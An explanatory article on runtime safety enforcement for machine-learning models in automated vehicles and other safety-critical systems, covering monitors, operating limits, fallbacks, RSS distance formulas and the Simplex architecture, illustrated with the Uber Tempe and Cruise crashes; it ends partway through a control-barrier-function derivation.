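# Runtime safety enforcement for deployed machine learning models and the division of responsibility with human operators

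## What runtime enforcement is and who does what

Runtime enforcement means blocking, changing or replacing a machine learning model's action during operation so that the system stays within a stated limit. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Engineers use such models in cars, aircraft and surgical robots, where a wrong output can injure someone, so they add components that check the model, components that can overrule it, and a human operator who can step in. The operator may sit in the vehicle or in a distant control room. Runtime assurance is the wider engineering approach of using a simple, verified component to keep a complex, unverified one within bounds.

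The complex part can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him of the altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio three times, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

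A runtime monitor checks a model's inputs, internal state, outputs or effects while the system operates, and produces only a verdict. Enforcement changes what happens next. In the cockpit example, the voice was monitoring and the pull-up was enforcement. Writers often treat the two as one. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, use "safety monitor" for detection and reaction combined. They also found that most studies of monitoring for learned models cover how to raise a flag but not what the system should do about it.

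### Why testing before deployment falls short

Runtime enforcement is necessary because a team cannot establish before release that a learned model works. Engineers can partly verify conventional software by checking it against its specification, but a learned model has no complete specification. For example, a factory robot must not collide with a human. With a laser scanner, engineers can turn this requirement into a rule that compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, as Ferreira and colleagues describe. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for a person in a camera image, because nobody can define what a person looks like in pixel values. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that this is usually why the team chose a learned model.

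Testing every input is impossible too. A grey image of ten by ten pixels with 256 brightness levels can take more than 10^240 forms, and a car's camera delivers far larger images many times a second. Testers therefore use a sample, which covers the situations that somebody thought of. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates cars on automatic braking with a pedestrian dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) describes tests in which researchers changed the dummy's clothes and drove three cars at it at 25 mph, with and without lighting at the crosswalk. Neither the Honda CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, a pattern much like the one roadworkers wear to be visible to drivers. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one run, so not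 every such system has this weakness, but the Honda had it despite an "advanced" rating for night performance.

The arithmetic is worse for rare failures. Hobbs and colleagues explain that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 114 years to log a billion hours.

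Conditions also change after testing ends. A pedestrian detector trained on summer images then has to detect people in winter coats. In June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, recalled nearly 4,000 of them after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Fixes need monitoring too. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had already issued a software fix for cars that drove past stopped buses, but most of the reported incidents happened after the date the company said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query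 into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...*. A query is only the start of an investigation, and Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

Nor can a team simply trust the model's own confidence score. A typical image classifier computes a raw score z for each class on its list and converts the scores with the softmax formula,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

which makes them add up to one. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 for "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" become roughly 0.99, 0.007 and 0.002. The 0.99 means that "car" outscored the other entries by a wide margin. It does not mean that the model is right 99 times in 100. If a dog crosses the road and the list has no dogs, the formula still shares out the whole of the confidence among the classes it has.

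Testing is still necessary. Hobbs and colleagues expect runtime assurance to add to engineers' confidence in a model, not replace it. A poor model with a good safeguard would brake every few minutes, which would sharply reduce its availability (the share of time in which the system functions normally). Regulators have taken a similar approach. The draft UN rules for automated driving rely more on safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the record of a March 2026 session on GlobalAutoRegs.

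### The chain of parts

Suppose a delivery van is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) along a city road. Its learned pedestrian detector turns camera images into a list of people and their positions, and its learned planner turns that list into steering, throttle and brake commands. Its makers designed it, and a regulator approved it, for mapped roads in dry weather at speeds up to 20 m/s. These conditions are its operating domain.

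A decision starts with data from the van's cameras and lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light. The detector and the planner process this data, and the planner issues a command. A monitor checks their work, but it can flag a sound output (a false alarm) or pass a dangerous one (a missed detection).

The enforcement mechanism sits between the planner and the brakes. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a function that takes the current state x and the desired command u_des and returns the command that the vehicle carries out, u_act. It must keep the system safe and, subject to that, keep u_act as close to u_des as possible. On an ordinary stretch of road, the two commands are identical. When they intervene, some designs switch to a simpler controller (the Simplex architecture), while others adjust the command only as much as safety requires.

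If the van is not allowed to continue driving normally, it needs a fallback, which could be stopping, slowing down, pulling over or handing control to a person. Choosing one is difficult. Ferreira and colleagues found that vehicles that depend on camera vision usually default to handing control back to a human driver or emergency braking. They consider the handover hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and they doubt that emergency braking is safe on a highway.

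The operator comes at the end of the chain, and in many designs gets whatever time the other parts have left over.

### One missed pedestrian

A pedestrian steps into the van's lane 60 metres ahead. The van is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² on the dry road, so its stopping distance is v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 metres. That leaves 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds, for everything that has to happen before full braking begins. If full braking starts any later, the van will have left its safe set, the states from which it can still avoid every forbidden state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

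Now let the detector miss the pedestrian. Its list is empty, so the planner holds 20 m/s. The error is still recoverable at several points:

- The lidar returns an echo from something in the lane, provided that the van has a lidar and does not depend on the camera alone.
- The detector may find the person in a later image. At ten images a second, each further miss costs two metres.
- A monitor can compare the lidar echoes with the detector's list and find an object that the list does not explain. If it takes half a second to be sure, it has spent ten metres.
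- The enforcement mechanism can replace "hold speed" with full braking, and the fallback then brings the van to a halt in its lane.
- An operator who is watching the road can brake without waiting for any of this.

Braking late still helps. If the brakes come on at 15 metres, the van hits the pedestrian at about 12.6 m/s instead of 20 m/s, with 40 per cent of the energy it would have had without braking. Slowing also gives a walking person more time to get clear.

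Something close to this happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle running at about 45 mph killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, the sensors worked, and radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, so the monitoring worked in that sense, but very late.

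The system did not enforce an emergency stop. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because its engineers worried about violent braking for hazards that were not there. After that second, the software could brake at its maximum of 0.71 g only if that would prevent the crash altogether, although the car could manage 0.92 g on that road. It calculated that braking at 0.71 g would not prevent the crash, so it planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show until about a second before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to spot the pedestrian and start to respond.

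The car had another safeguard, Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking, but Uber disabled it during autonomous driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British body, supported the same conclusion. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash.

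### Errors that can hurt someone

Learned models make mistakes constantly, but most do not matter. If an automated van's detector mistakes a tree for a street lamp, the van still drives correctly. If the detector misses a person 150 metres away for a fifth of a second, the van loses four metres of a generous safety margin. The same miss at 26 metres uses up the whole margin. An error matters for safety only if it can lead to harm in the current situation, so judging it requires more than the model's output. It also requires knowing the speed, the distance and how the rest of the system uses that output.

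The Tempe crash shows how the rest of a system can make a classification error more dangerous. A car should avoid both bicycles and vehicles, even if it confuses one with the other. Uber's software, however, discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Each time it relabelled the woman, it treated her as a new object with no past movement, and it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was.

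False detections can also do harm. If the van's detector reports a person on an empty road and the planner brakes hard, a lorry ten metres behind may not stop in time.

Harm can also occur without any missed detection. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that is accurate, a better detector would have changed little, but an operating limit that required a lower speed past the parked cars might have helped.

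### Five roles for the operator

"Human oversight" can mean supervising continuously, answering questions, approving actions, overriding them, or taking over the driving. These jobs have little in common, and each places different demands on the operator.

| Role | Example with the van | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising continuously | Watches the road from the driver's seat, ready to brake | A second or two to react, at any point in the trip | A direct view of the road and of what the van is about to do | To intervene at once, without permission |
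| Answering questions | Tells a stopped van whether the lorry ahead is parked | Seconds to minutes, with the van stopped or slow | Live images and a precise question | To answer, while the van's own limits stay in force |
| Approving actions | Confirms a detour before the van starts it | As long as the action can safely wait | The proposed action, its likely effects and the alternatives | To refuse, with a safe default if no answer comes |
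| Overriding | Cancels a lane change | Less than the time until the action becomes irreversible | The current action and the traffic around it | To prevail over the planner |
| Taking over | Drives on after a takeover request, the van's demand that a person resume control | Enough to build up a picture of the traffic first | Speed, surroundings and what has failed | Full control of steering and brakes |

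At 20 m/s, the van travels 20 metres for every second an operator spends thinking. Of these operators, only the one already watching the road has a realistic chance of saving the pedestrian at 60 metres. The others can help only after the van has slowed or stopped, so they depend on a fallback that can slow or stop it without them.

Approval also differs from the rest because the system needs the approver's contribution to produce any output. Baum and Laux's taxonomy, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies, separates people in this role from people who stand outside the process and can correct it. An approver who says yes as a matter of routine provides no oversight, so approval is not necessarily the stronger safeguard, even though nothing happens without it.

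Operators need real authority that they can use immediately. In the air traffic control example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), controllers may override or ignore the software's recommendations on the spot and may disable a system that malfunctions, while their supervisors watch workload and performance across several sectors. The Uber operator had comparable authority, since she could disengage the system by touching the brake. But she lacked timely information. The software gave no alert when it began to suppress braking, even though the design depended on her acting in that second. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet, a task Uber had assigned to a second person in the car until about five months before the crash. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back, and the person in the driver's seat had only to watch the road and take control in an emergency.

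## Setting operating limits and choosing a fallback

Before a mechanism can enforce a limit, somebody has to write it in a form that a computer can check. No sensor measures an aim such as "the van must not hit anyone." Safety engineers usually turn such an aim into a measurable limit in four steps. They list the hazards, state in words what the system must never do, turn each statement into a condition on quantities the monitor can observe, and choose how the system reacts when the condition fails.

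### From hazards to conditions

Listing hazards and stating objectives does not require new methods for machine learning. Ferreira and colleagues cite a team that derived safety objectives with a form of HAZOP, a type of hazard study that began in the chemical industry. In a HAZOP, engineers take each function of a system and apply guide words to it, such as "no", "more" and "late". For the van's pedestrian detector, this might produce the following entries:

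- No detection. The van must not hit a person whom the detector missed. The monitor can observe a lidar echo in the lane that matches nothing on the detector's list. The van brakes.
- More detections than people. The van must not brake hard on an empty road. The monitor can observe a "person" who appears in one image and vanishes in the next, with no lidar echo in the same place. The van eases off the throttle and waits for another image.
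- Late detection. The van must not act on old information. The monitor can observe the age of the latest list. If it exceeds a fifth of a second, the van slows down.

Turning the words into a condition is easy when the sensor measures what matters, as the factory robot's laser scanner does. On a public road, a rule based on distance alone is too crude. Ferreira and colleagues show this with the example of an automatic emergency brake, which should stop the vehicle for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving car. A simple laser reading does not distinguish between the two, and a vehicle that stopped for everything the laser detected would make little progress. A camera does capture the difference, but only in pixel values, so the rule would again have to define a person in pixels.

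They write the condition in terms of the input, internal activity or output of the learned model that finds pedestrians. This makes the condition checkable but also dependent on the model. If the detector has missed someone, the condition "No person on the detector's list within 50 metres" can be met even when that person is within 50 metres. The first entry above therefore also uses the lidar.

Hazard analysis can also show when an error matters. Ferreira and colleagues report that Dreossi and others found an obstacle detector's errors threatened a car only at certain speeds and distances, and that Salay and others assessed how severe the consequences of different classification errors would be. Ferreira and colleagues knew of no runtime monitor that used this idea, but they considered it promising. A monitor that ignored disagreements about distant objects would raise fewer false alarms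 and lose little safety.

### Writing down the operating domain

All these conditions assume that the van is inside its operating domain. The van can check its position and speed, but "dry weather" is not yet a usable limit. Grip is the attribute that matters, and a road stays wet after the rain stops, so a rain sensor can report dry weather while the road is still slippery. A usable entry in the operating domain specifies the relevant attribute, its limit, the signal that measures it and how quickly it can change.

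For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 34503 provides a common structure for this description, which the industry calls an operational design domain. It groups attributes under scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). Its main use is to stop teams from overlooking attributes. For example, at the entry for light, the van's makers would notice that they had never decided whether it may drive at night.

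An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware failures and software bugs. ISO 21448 covers failures that occur when every part works as built but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera faces a low sun. Engineers applying ISO 21448 look for conditions that trigger such failures, then improve the design or restrict where and when the system operates. The van's makers could exclude driving towards a sun less than ten degrees above the horizon. The van could check this limit from the time, its position and its heading, without using the camera.

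How the van detects that it is leaving its domain depends on how much notice it gets. The edge of the mapped area is known before the trip starts, so the route planner can avoid it. The rain sensor and wheel slip usually give minutes of notice for rain. With fog or a construction site, the van may have only seconds. A map won't show that a road crew closed a ramp that morning, and in the cases behind Waymo's June 2026 recall, the taxis drove past such closures.

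Software can also check the camera images themselves. Ferreira and colleagues report that traditional image processing is good at finding sensor defects and changes in light or weather, and that one team used it to find water drops in driving images. It is poor at noticing subtler changes, such as an unfamiliar kind of object. They consider input checks effective if the developers have defined the domain clearly and the model is reliable within it. Learned models are often unreliable even within their domain, so a vehicle operating inside its domain still needs a monitor on the model.

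The alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to finish. If a self-driving van needs 200 metres to find a place to pull over, it must react at least 200 metres before the mapped road ends. The van also needs separate thresholds for leaving normal operation and for resuming it. With a single threshold, a light drizzle could make it switch between normal operation and the fallback every few seconds.

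### How much distance the van needs

Braking determines how fast the van may drive and how close it may come to an obstacle. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules developed at Mobileye, a company that supplies driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) acknowledge that no car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash, since a car with traffic on every side can do nothing if another car swerves into it. They instead require that an automated car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others, an idea they take from the legal duty of care.

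They also wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. By their calculation, a car that averages one accident every N hours has at least a 13 per cent chance of completing N test hours without one. If engineers then change the planning software, they have to start counting test hours again from zero.

The simplest RSS rule is not to hit someone from behind. The smallest safe gap between a rear vehicle and a front vehicle travelling in the same direction is

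d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)}.

The variables are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front vehicles
- ρ, the response time of the rear vehicle, from the moment the gap becomes unsafe until it brakes
- a_max,accel, the most that the rear vehicle may accelerate during the response time
- a_min,brake, the least deceleration that the rear vehicle will achieve after that
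- a_max,brake, the hardest braking it expects from the front vehicle

The first two terms are the distance the rear vehicle covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last is the distance the front vehicle covers while stopping, which the rear vehicle can also use.

Suppose the van approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, so the last term is zero. The van takes 0.4 seconds to respond and does not accelerate in that time, so it travels 20 × 0.4 = 8 metres before braking. Its makers count on braking at 5 m/s², which adds 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. The sensors may misplace the obstacle by 2 metres, which brings the total to 50 metres.

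On the dry road in the earlier example, the van could brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 25 metres. The lower figure of 5 m/s² allows for a heavy load or worn tyres. If the van were allowed to accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response time, it would need about 53 metres instead of 50, so a rule against accelerating near an obstacle reduces the distance needed by about 3 metres.

Now let rain halve the braking to 2.5 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 80 metres, and the total becomes 90 metres. If the van can detect obstacles only 50 metres away, it must slow down until it can stop within that range. After subtracting the 2 metres for sensor error, the condition is

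0.4v + v² / (2 × 2.5) = 48,

which gives a speed of about 14.5 m/s, or 52 km/h. If fog also cuts the detection range to 30 metres, the limit falls to about 10.9 m/s. The speed limit therefore has to be a function of grip and detection range. A single number would be too high in bad conditions or needlessly low in good ones. The van's approval covers only dry weather, but it still needs a wet-road limit, because it has to get off the road when the rain starts.

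The same calculation applies to areas the van cannot see. If a child could step out from behind a parked vehicle 10 metres ahead, the van can stop in time on a dry road only if it is travelling at about 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) or less. Another RSS rule is to be careful where visibility is limited.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the rear vehicle its response time, then requires it to brake at a_min,brake or more until the gap is safe again. If the vehicle stops and the gap is still too small, it must not start again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents rear-end collisions. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe. From that moment the rear vehicle follows the prescribed response, which ends either with a safe gap or with the vehicle stopped short of the one in front. The same argument then applies to the rest of the trip.

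### What the guarantee rests on

An obvious objection is that the guarantee depends entirely on the assumed values. Suppose the van follows a car, both at 20 m/s, and the van's makers assume that the car will not brake harder than 6 m/s². Leaving sensor error aside, the formula allows a gap of 14.7 metres. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres while the van needs 48, and the van hits it at about 9 m/s despite having followed every rule.

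More cautious values require longer gaps. An assumed maximum braking rate of 8 m/s² gives a gap of 23 metres, and 10 m/s² gives 28. If the van had to allow for a car that could stop instantly, it would have to keep 48 metres, or 2.4 seconds, behind everyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such a gap would not allow traffic to flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, possibly with different ones for wet or icy roads. This would make it clear what each driver may expect of the others, but a car with better brakes could still brake harder than the assumed maximum.

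A stricter proof does not help either. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the safe distances as theorems, including the case of two cars driving towards each other in one lane. The proofs show that the distances are long enough if the assumptions hold, but whether they hold on a particular road has to be measured. Hobbs and colleagues note that, in runtime assurance generally, a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. One remedy they describe is to include the uncertainty in the model and calculate with it.

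The objection is correct, but it is a weak reason to reject the formula, because any safe distance depends on assumptions about braking, and here they are few and explicit. The van can check some of them by recording its deceleration each time it brakes, and it can lower a_min,brake if the brakes or the road get worse. It cannot test the brakes of the car ahead, so the van's makers should choose a more cautious value for that car's braking.

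Two other limitations seem more serious. The formula needs the distance to a pedestrian, which is unavailable if the detector misses that pedestrian. The 2 metres allowed for sensor error cover only small errors in the position of a pedestrian who has been detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat missed detections as a separate problem and propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect every object.

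The other limitation is that a car can avoid blame without avoiding harm. When the van brakes for a pedestrian and a lorry ten metres behind runs into it, RSS places the responsibility on the lorry. This choice is practical, because a car that also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind could face contradictory demands to brake and accelerate. But the people in the van may still be hurt, so its makers must include the lorry in the hazard analysis even though the lorry's driver would be at fault.

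### Comparing fallbacks

When the van is not allowed to continue normally, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state in which it has stopped or is operating in a reduced mode. The risk is minimal relative to the options available at that moment. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but can kill someone on a motorway at night.

Engineers need to choose the fallback before they calculate the limits, because the safe set depends on the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method for systems whose safe set is hard to calculate directly, in which engineers pick a known backup manoeuvre and work out the states from which it succeeds. The van can wait until an obstacle is 50 metres away if its backup is braking at 5 m/s², but it has to start braking 110 metres away if the backup is a gentle stop at 2 m/s².

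| Fallback | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes | A following vehicle hits it, or it blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | Steering, a map and a clear view of the space beside the road | The vehicle moves into a person or object that it failed to detect |
| Reduce speed or function | Enough working parts and a tested lower limit | The fault gets worse during the rest of the trip |
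| Switch to a simpler system | A second controller that does not need the failed part | Both controllers depend on the same blind sensor |
| Withhold an output | A receiver that can manage without it | The receiver takes silence to mean that all is well |
| Hand over | An alert person with enough time | The person is not ready |

A vehicle can use several fallbacks, depending on what has failed. Cruise, a mostly General Motors-owned company that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, graded its cars' condition on a five-level scale, which it included in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. A car with a fault the system could tolerate completed its trip under tighter limits and returned for repair. If a fault threatened its ability to drive, the car pulled over. After a partial loss of the main driving system, a secondary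 system slowed the car and steered it out of places such as intersections. After a total loss, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

Stopping in lane comes last on the scale because it requires the least of a damaged car, though the lane is not the safest place to stop. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but the car must be able to sense where it is going.

Switching to a simpler controller has a similar difficulty, because a good one may not exist. Ferreira and colleagues call switching the most widely used reaction, but point out that for many camera-based systems, nobody knows how to build a simple controller that works without a learned model.

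Sometimes a system can repair an output instead of abandoning it. Engineers have used software to remove haze from images, backup sensors to replace broken ones, and higher-resolution sensors to re-examine part of a scene. If a model cannot distinguish a car from a truck, the system could report "vehicle", which may be enough for the planner. Whether a repair works depends on the cause of the error. For example, a sharper image will not help a model recognise a dog if its classes do not include "dog".

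Withholding an output suits a system that advises someone. An image-reading program in a hospital can withhold a grade and leave the scan to a doctor. In the van, withholding an output could be disastrous, because if the planner treats a missing list from the detector as an empty one, the van will drive on as if the road were clear. The detector needs to send a separate signal for "unknown", and the planner needs a rule for responding to it, such as slowing down.

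Handing over to a driver lets a person handle the hardest cases, but it works only if that person can take control in the time left.

### Systems that cannot stop

An aeroplane needs forward speed to stay in the air, so it cannot stop and wait for help. The F-16 over Arizona needed a manoeuvre as its fallback, so it rolled its wings level and climbed. Hobbs and colleagues also give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. At 31 metres the second aircraft is within the limit, but if it is closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time, it has already left its safe set.

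A small drone can land as a fallback, but in a city it must find ground without people on it. Ferreira and colleagues cite this as a task for which engineers have to use deep neural networks on camera images. If the drone is landing because its vision has failed, the fallback depends on the system that failed. The designers can reduce this dependence by choosing landing sites before the flight and keeping the drone within reach of one.

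A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who may be unable to breathe alone. If it stops, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. If a learned model adjusts the pressure and rate, and a monitor finds its settings unreliable, the machine should return to fixed settings that a clinician has approved, keep ventilating, and sound an alarm. Staff also need a hand-operated bag within reach of the bed in case the machine itself fails.

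The right fallback can differ between two uses of the same device. An infusion pump can usually stop giving a painkiller without immediate danger, but stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure can kill the patient. A team therefore cannot label "off" as the safe state without knowing what the device is doing for the patient at that moment.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who had crossed against the signal and paused in its lane. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove forward about 20 feet to pull over, dragging her underneath.

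The most detailed account comes from the company's side. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise published the firm's report together with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none from inside General Motors. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, and Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied. These are reasons for caution, although the technical findings are unflattering to Cruise.

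According to Exponent, the Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software had been tracking both the Nissan and the woman, but its planning did not allow for a collision between them that could send her into the Cruise car's path. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, which Exponent calculated was the last moment the car could have started braking and avoided her. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an alert one would not have driven on afterwards without checking what had happened.

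The car drove on because its software misclassified the impact. The software chose its response partly according to where on the car a collision occurred, and a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The woman was lying low on the ground, and just before impact the lidar sensors detected only her raised leg. The collision detection system used an inaccurate record of her position and classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered the less severe response of stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software did not accept the position and moved the car again.

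Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, and no monitor established that a person was under the car. A check on the wheels finally stopped the car. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the software treated this as a fault and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest three seconds later.

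Exponent found no sensor or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The crash is therefore a good example of the problem that ISO 21448 addresses, in which the parts work as built but the design fails. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person, so its failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the response. It had no equally cautious rule for uncertainty about an object's position. If it had treated a doubtful impact as a frontal one, the car would have stayed where it was.

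Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the same explanation and covers 950 units of the driving system. Cruise reported that the car would have remained stationary with the software fix. NHTSA (2023) warned in its recall summary that further movement after a crash could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. NHTSA said it had also opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise vehicles took enough care around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the pull-over manoeuvre. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging.

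A fallback thus relies on perception too, and it may have to work just after perception has failed. The collision that triggered Cruise's pull-over also hid the woman from the sensors. A fallback that moves the vehicle should therefore require positive evidence that the space around and underneath the vehicle is clear. Failing to detect an obstacle is not enough evidence, especially after an impact. Standing still requires less information and gives remote staff or rescuers time to look, so it is the better default after contact with a person. It cannot be an absolute rule, because a car may stop on a railway crossing or catch fire.

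Such cases are too rare for a team to discover by driving. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash. But a fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks. A team has to stage these situations in simulation and on a test track, with a dummy under the car and the sensors blocked, before it lets the fallback move the vehicle.

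## Enforcing limits on a model's actions

Once the limit and the fallback are chosen, the enforcement mechanism between the planner and the brakes has to apply them many times a second. It uses the van's position and speed, so it does not depend on how the planner produced the command. Hobbs and colleagues count this independence among the main advantages of runtime assurance, because engineers can retrain or replace the model without verifying the mechanism again.

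### Allowed states and safe states

Suppose the van is approaching a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of its distance to the obstacle, d, and its speed, v. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the earlier allowances for delay and sensor error and assume the van brakes at b = 5 m/s² as soon as it receives the command.

The allowed set contains every state in which the van has not hit the obstacle, so d only has to be zero or more. The safe set is smaller. It contains the states from which the van can still stop in time:

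h = d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0.

The quantity h is the distance left between the van and the obstacle if the van brakes fully now. At 20 m/s the braking distance is 40 metres, so h is 60 metres when the obstacle is 100 metres away and zero when it is 40 metres away. When the obstacle is 30 metres away, h is −10 metres, so the state is allowed but no longer safe.

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. To check this for the van, engineers calculate how fast h changes when the van accelerates at a rate a, which is negative when it brakes:

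dh/dt = −v − va/b.

At constant speed, a is zero and the van's margin shrinks at v metres per second. Under full braking, a equals −b, the two terms cancel, and h stays constant until the van stops. Full braking therefore keeps the van in the safe set from any state in it. Braking gently at 2 m/s² does not, because at 40 metres the van would leave the set immediately. Whether a set is forward invariant thus depends on how the system is controlled.

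For most real vehicles, nobody can write the safe set as a short formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe two alternatives. Engineers can calculate a safe region before the system goes into use, but the calculation becomes intractable for complex systems and often yields a region much smaller than the true safe set. Or they can have the system simulate a known backup manoeuvre during operation. The system then checks that every simulated state is allowed and that the vehicle can remain in the last one indefinitely, which could be a standstill for a van or a circle at a safe height for a fixed-wing aircraft. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead it runs.

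### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot verify with a simple one that they can. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In the van, it works as follows:

1. The planner issues a command.
2. The monitor calculates the state the van would be in one step later if it carried out the command.
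3. If that state is in the safe set, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it is not, the switch discards the command and connects the backup controller, which brakes at 5 m/s².

The safety argument is an induction over the steps. If the van is in the safe set now, either the planner's command keeps it there or the backup controller does. The same holds at the next step, so the van never leaves the safe set. At 20 m/s with ten checks a second, the van travels 2 metres between checks, so the switch happens between 42 and 40 metres from the obstacle.

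As with the operating domain, returning to normal operation needs a stricter condition than leaving it. Otherwise the van may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter, and it can wear out the actuators. A latched switch avoids it by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or an operator approving the return.

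Simplex needs an accurate state, a model that predicts the next step, a safe set and a backup controller. Engineers usually verify the backup controller and the switch thoroughly. Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant in which the backup controller can be a black box, even a neural network. At each step, the backup controller proposes an escape path, and the monitor simulates the path before accepting it. If a proposal fails, the vehicle follows the last path that passed. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the model it uses for simulation.

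### Changing the command as little as possible

Full braking at the last moment is uncomfortable for passengers and dangerous if a lorry is close behind. A safety filter based on a control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. The barrier function here is h, and the filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. With α = 0.5 per second, a van with 40 metres to spare may lose margin at up to 20 metres per second, and a van with 20 metres to spare at up to 10. Since the permitted rate falls to zero when h does, the margin never becomes negative.

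Putting the van's dh/dt into the condition and solving for the acceleration gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

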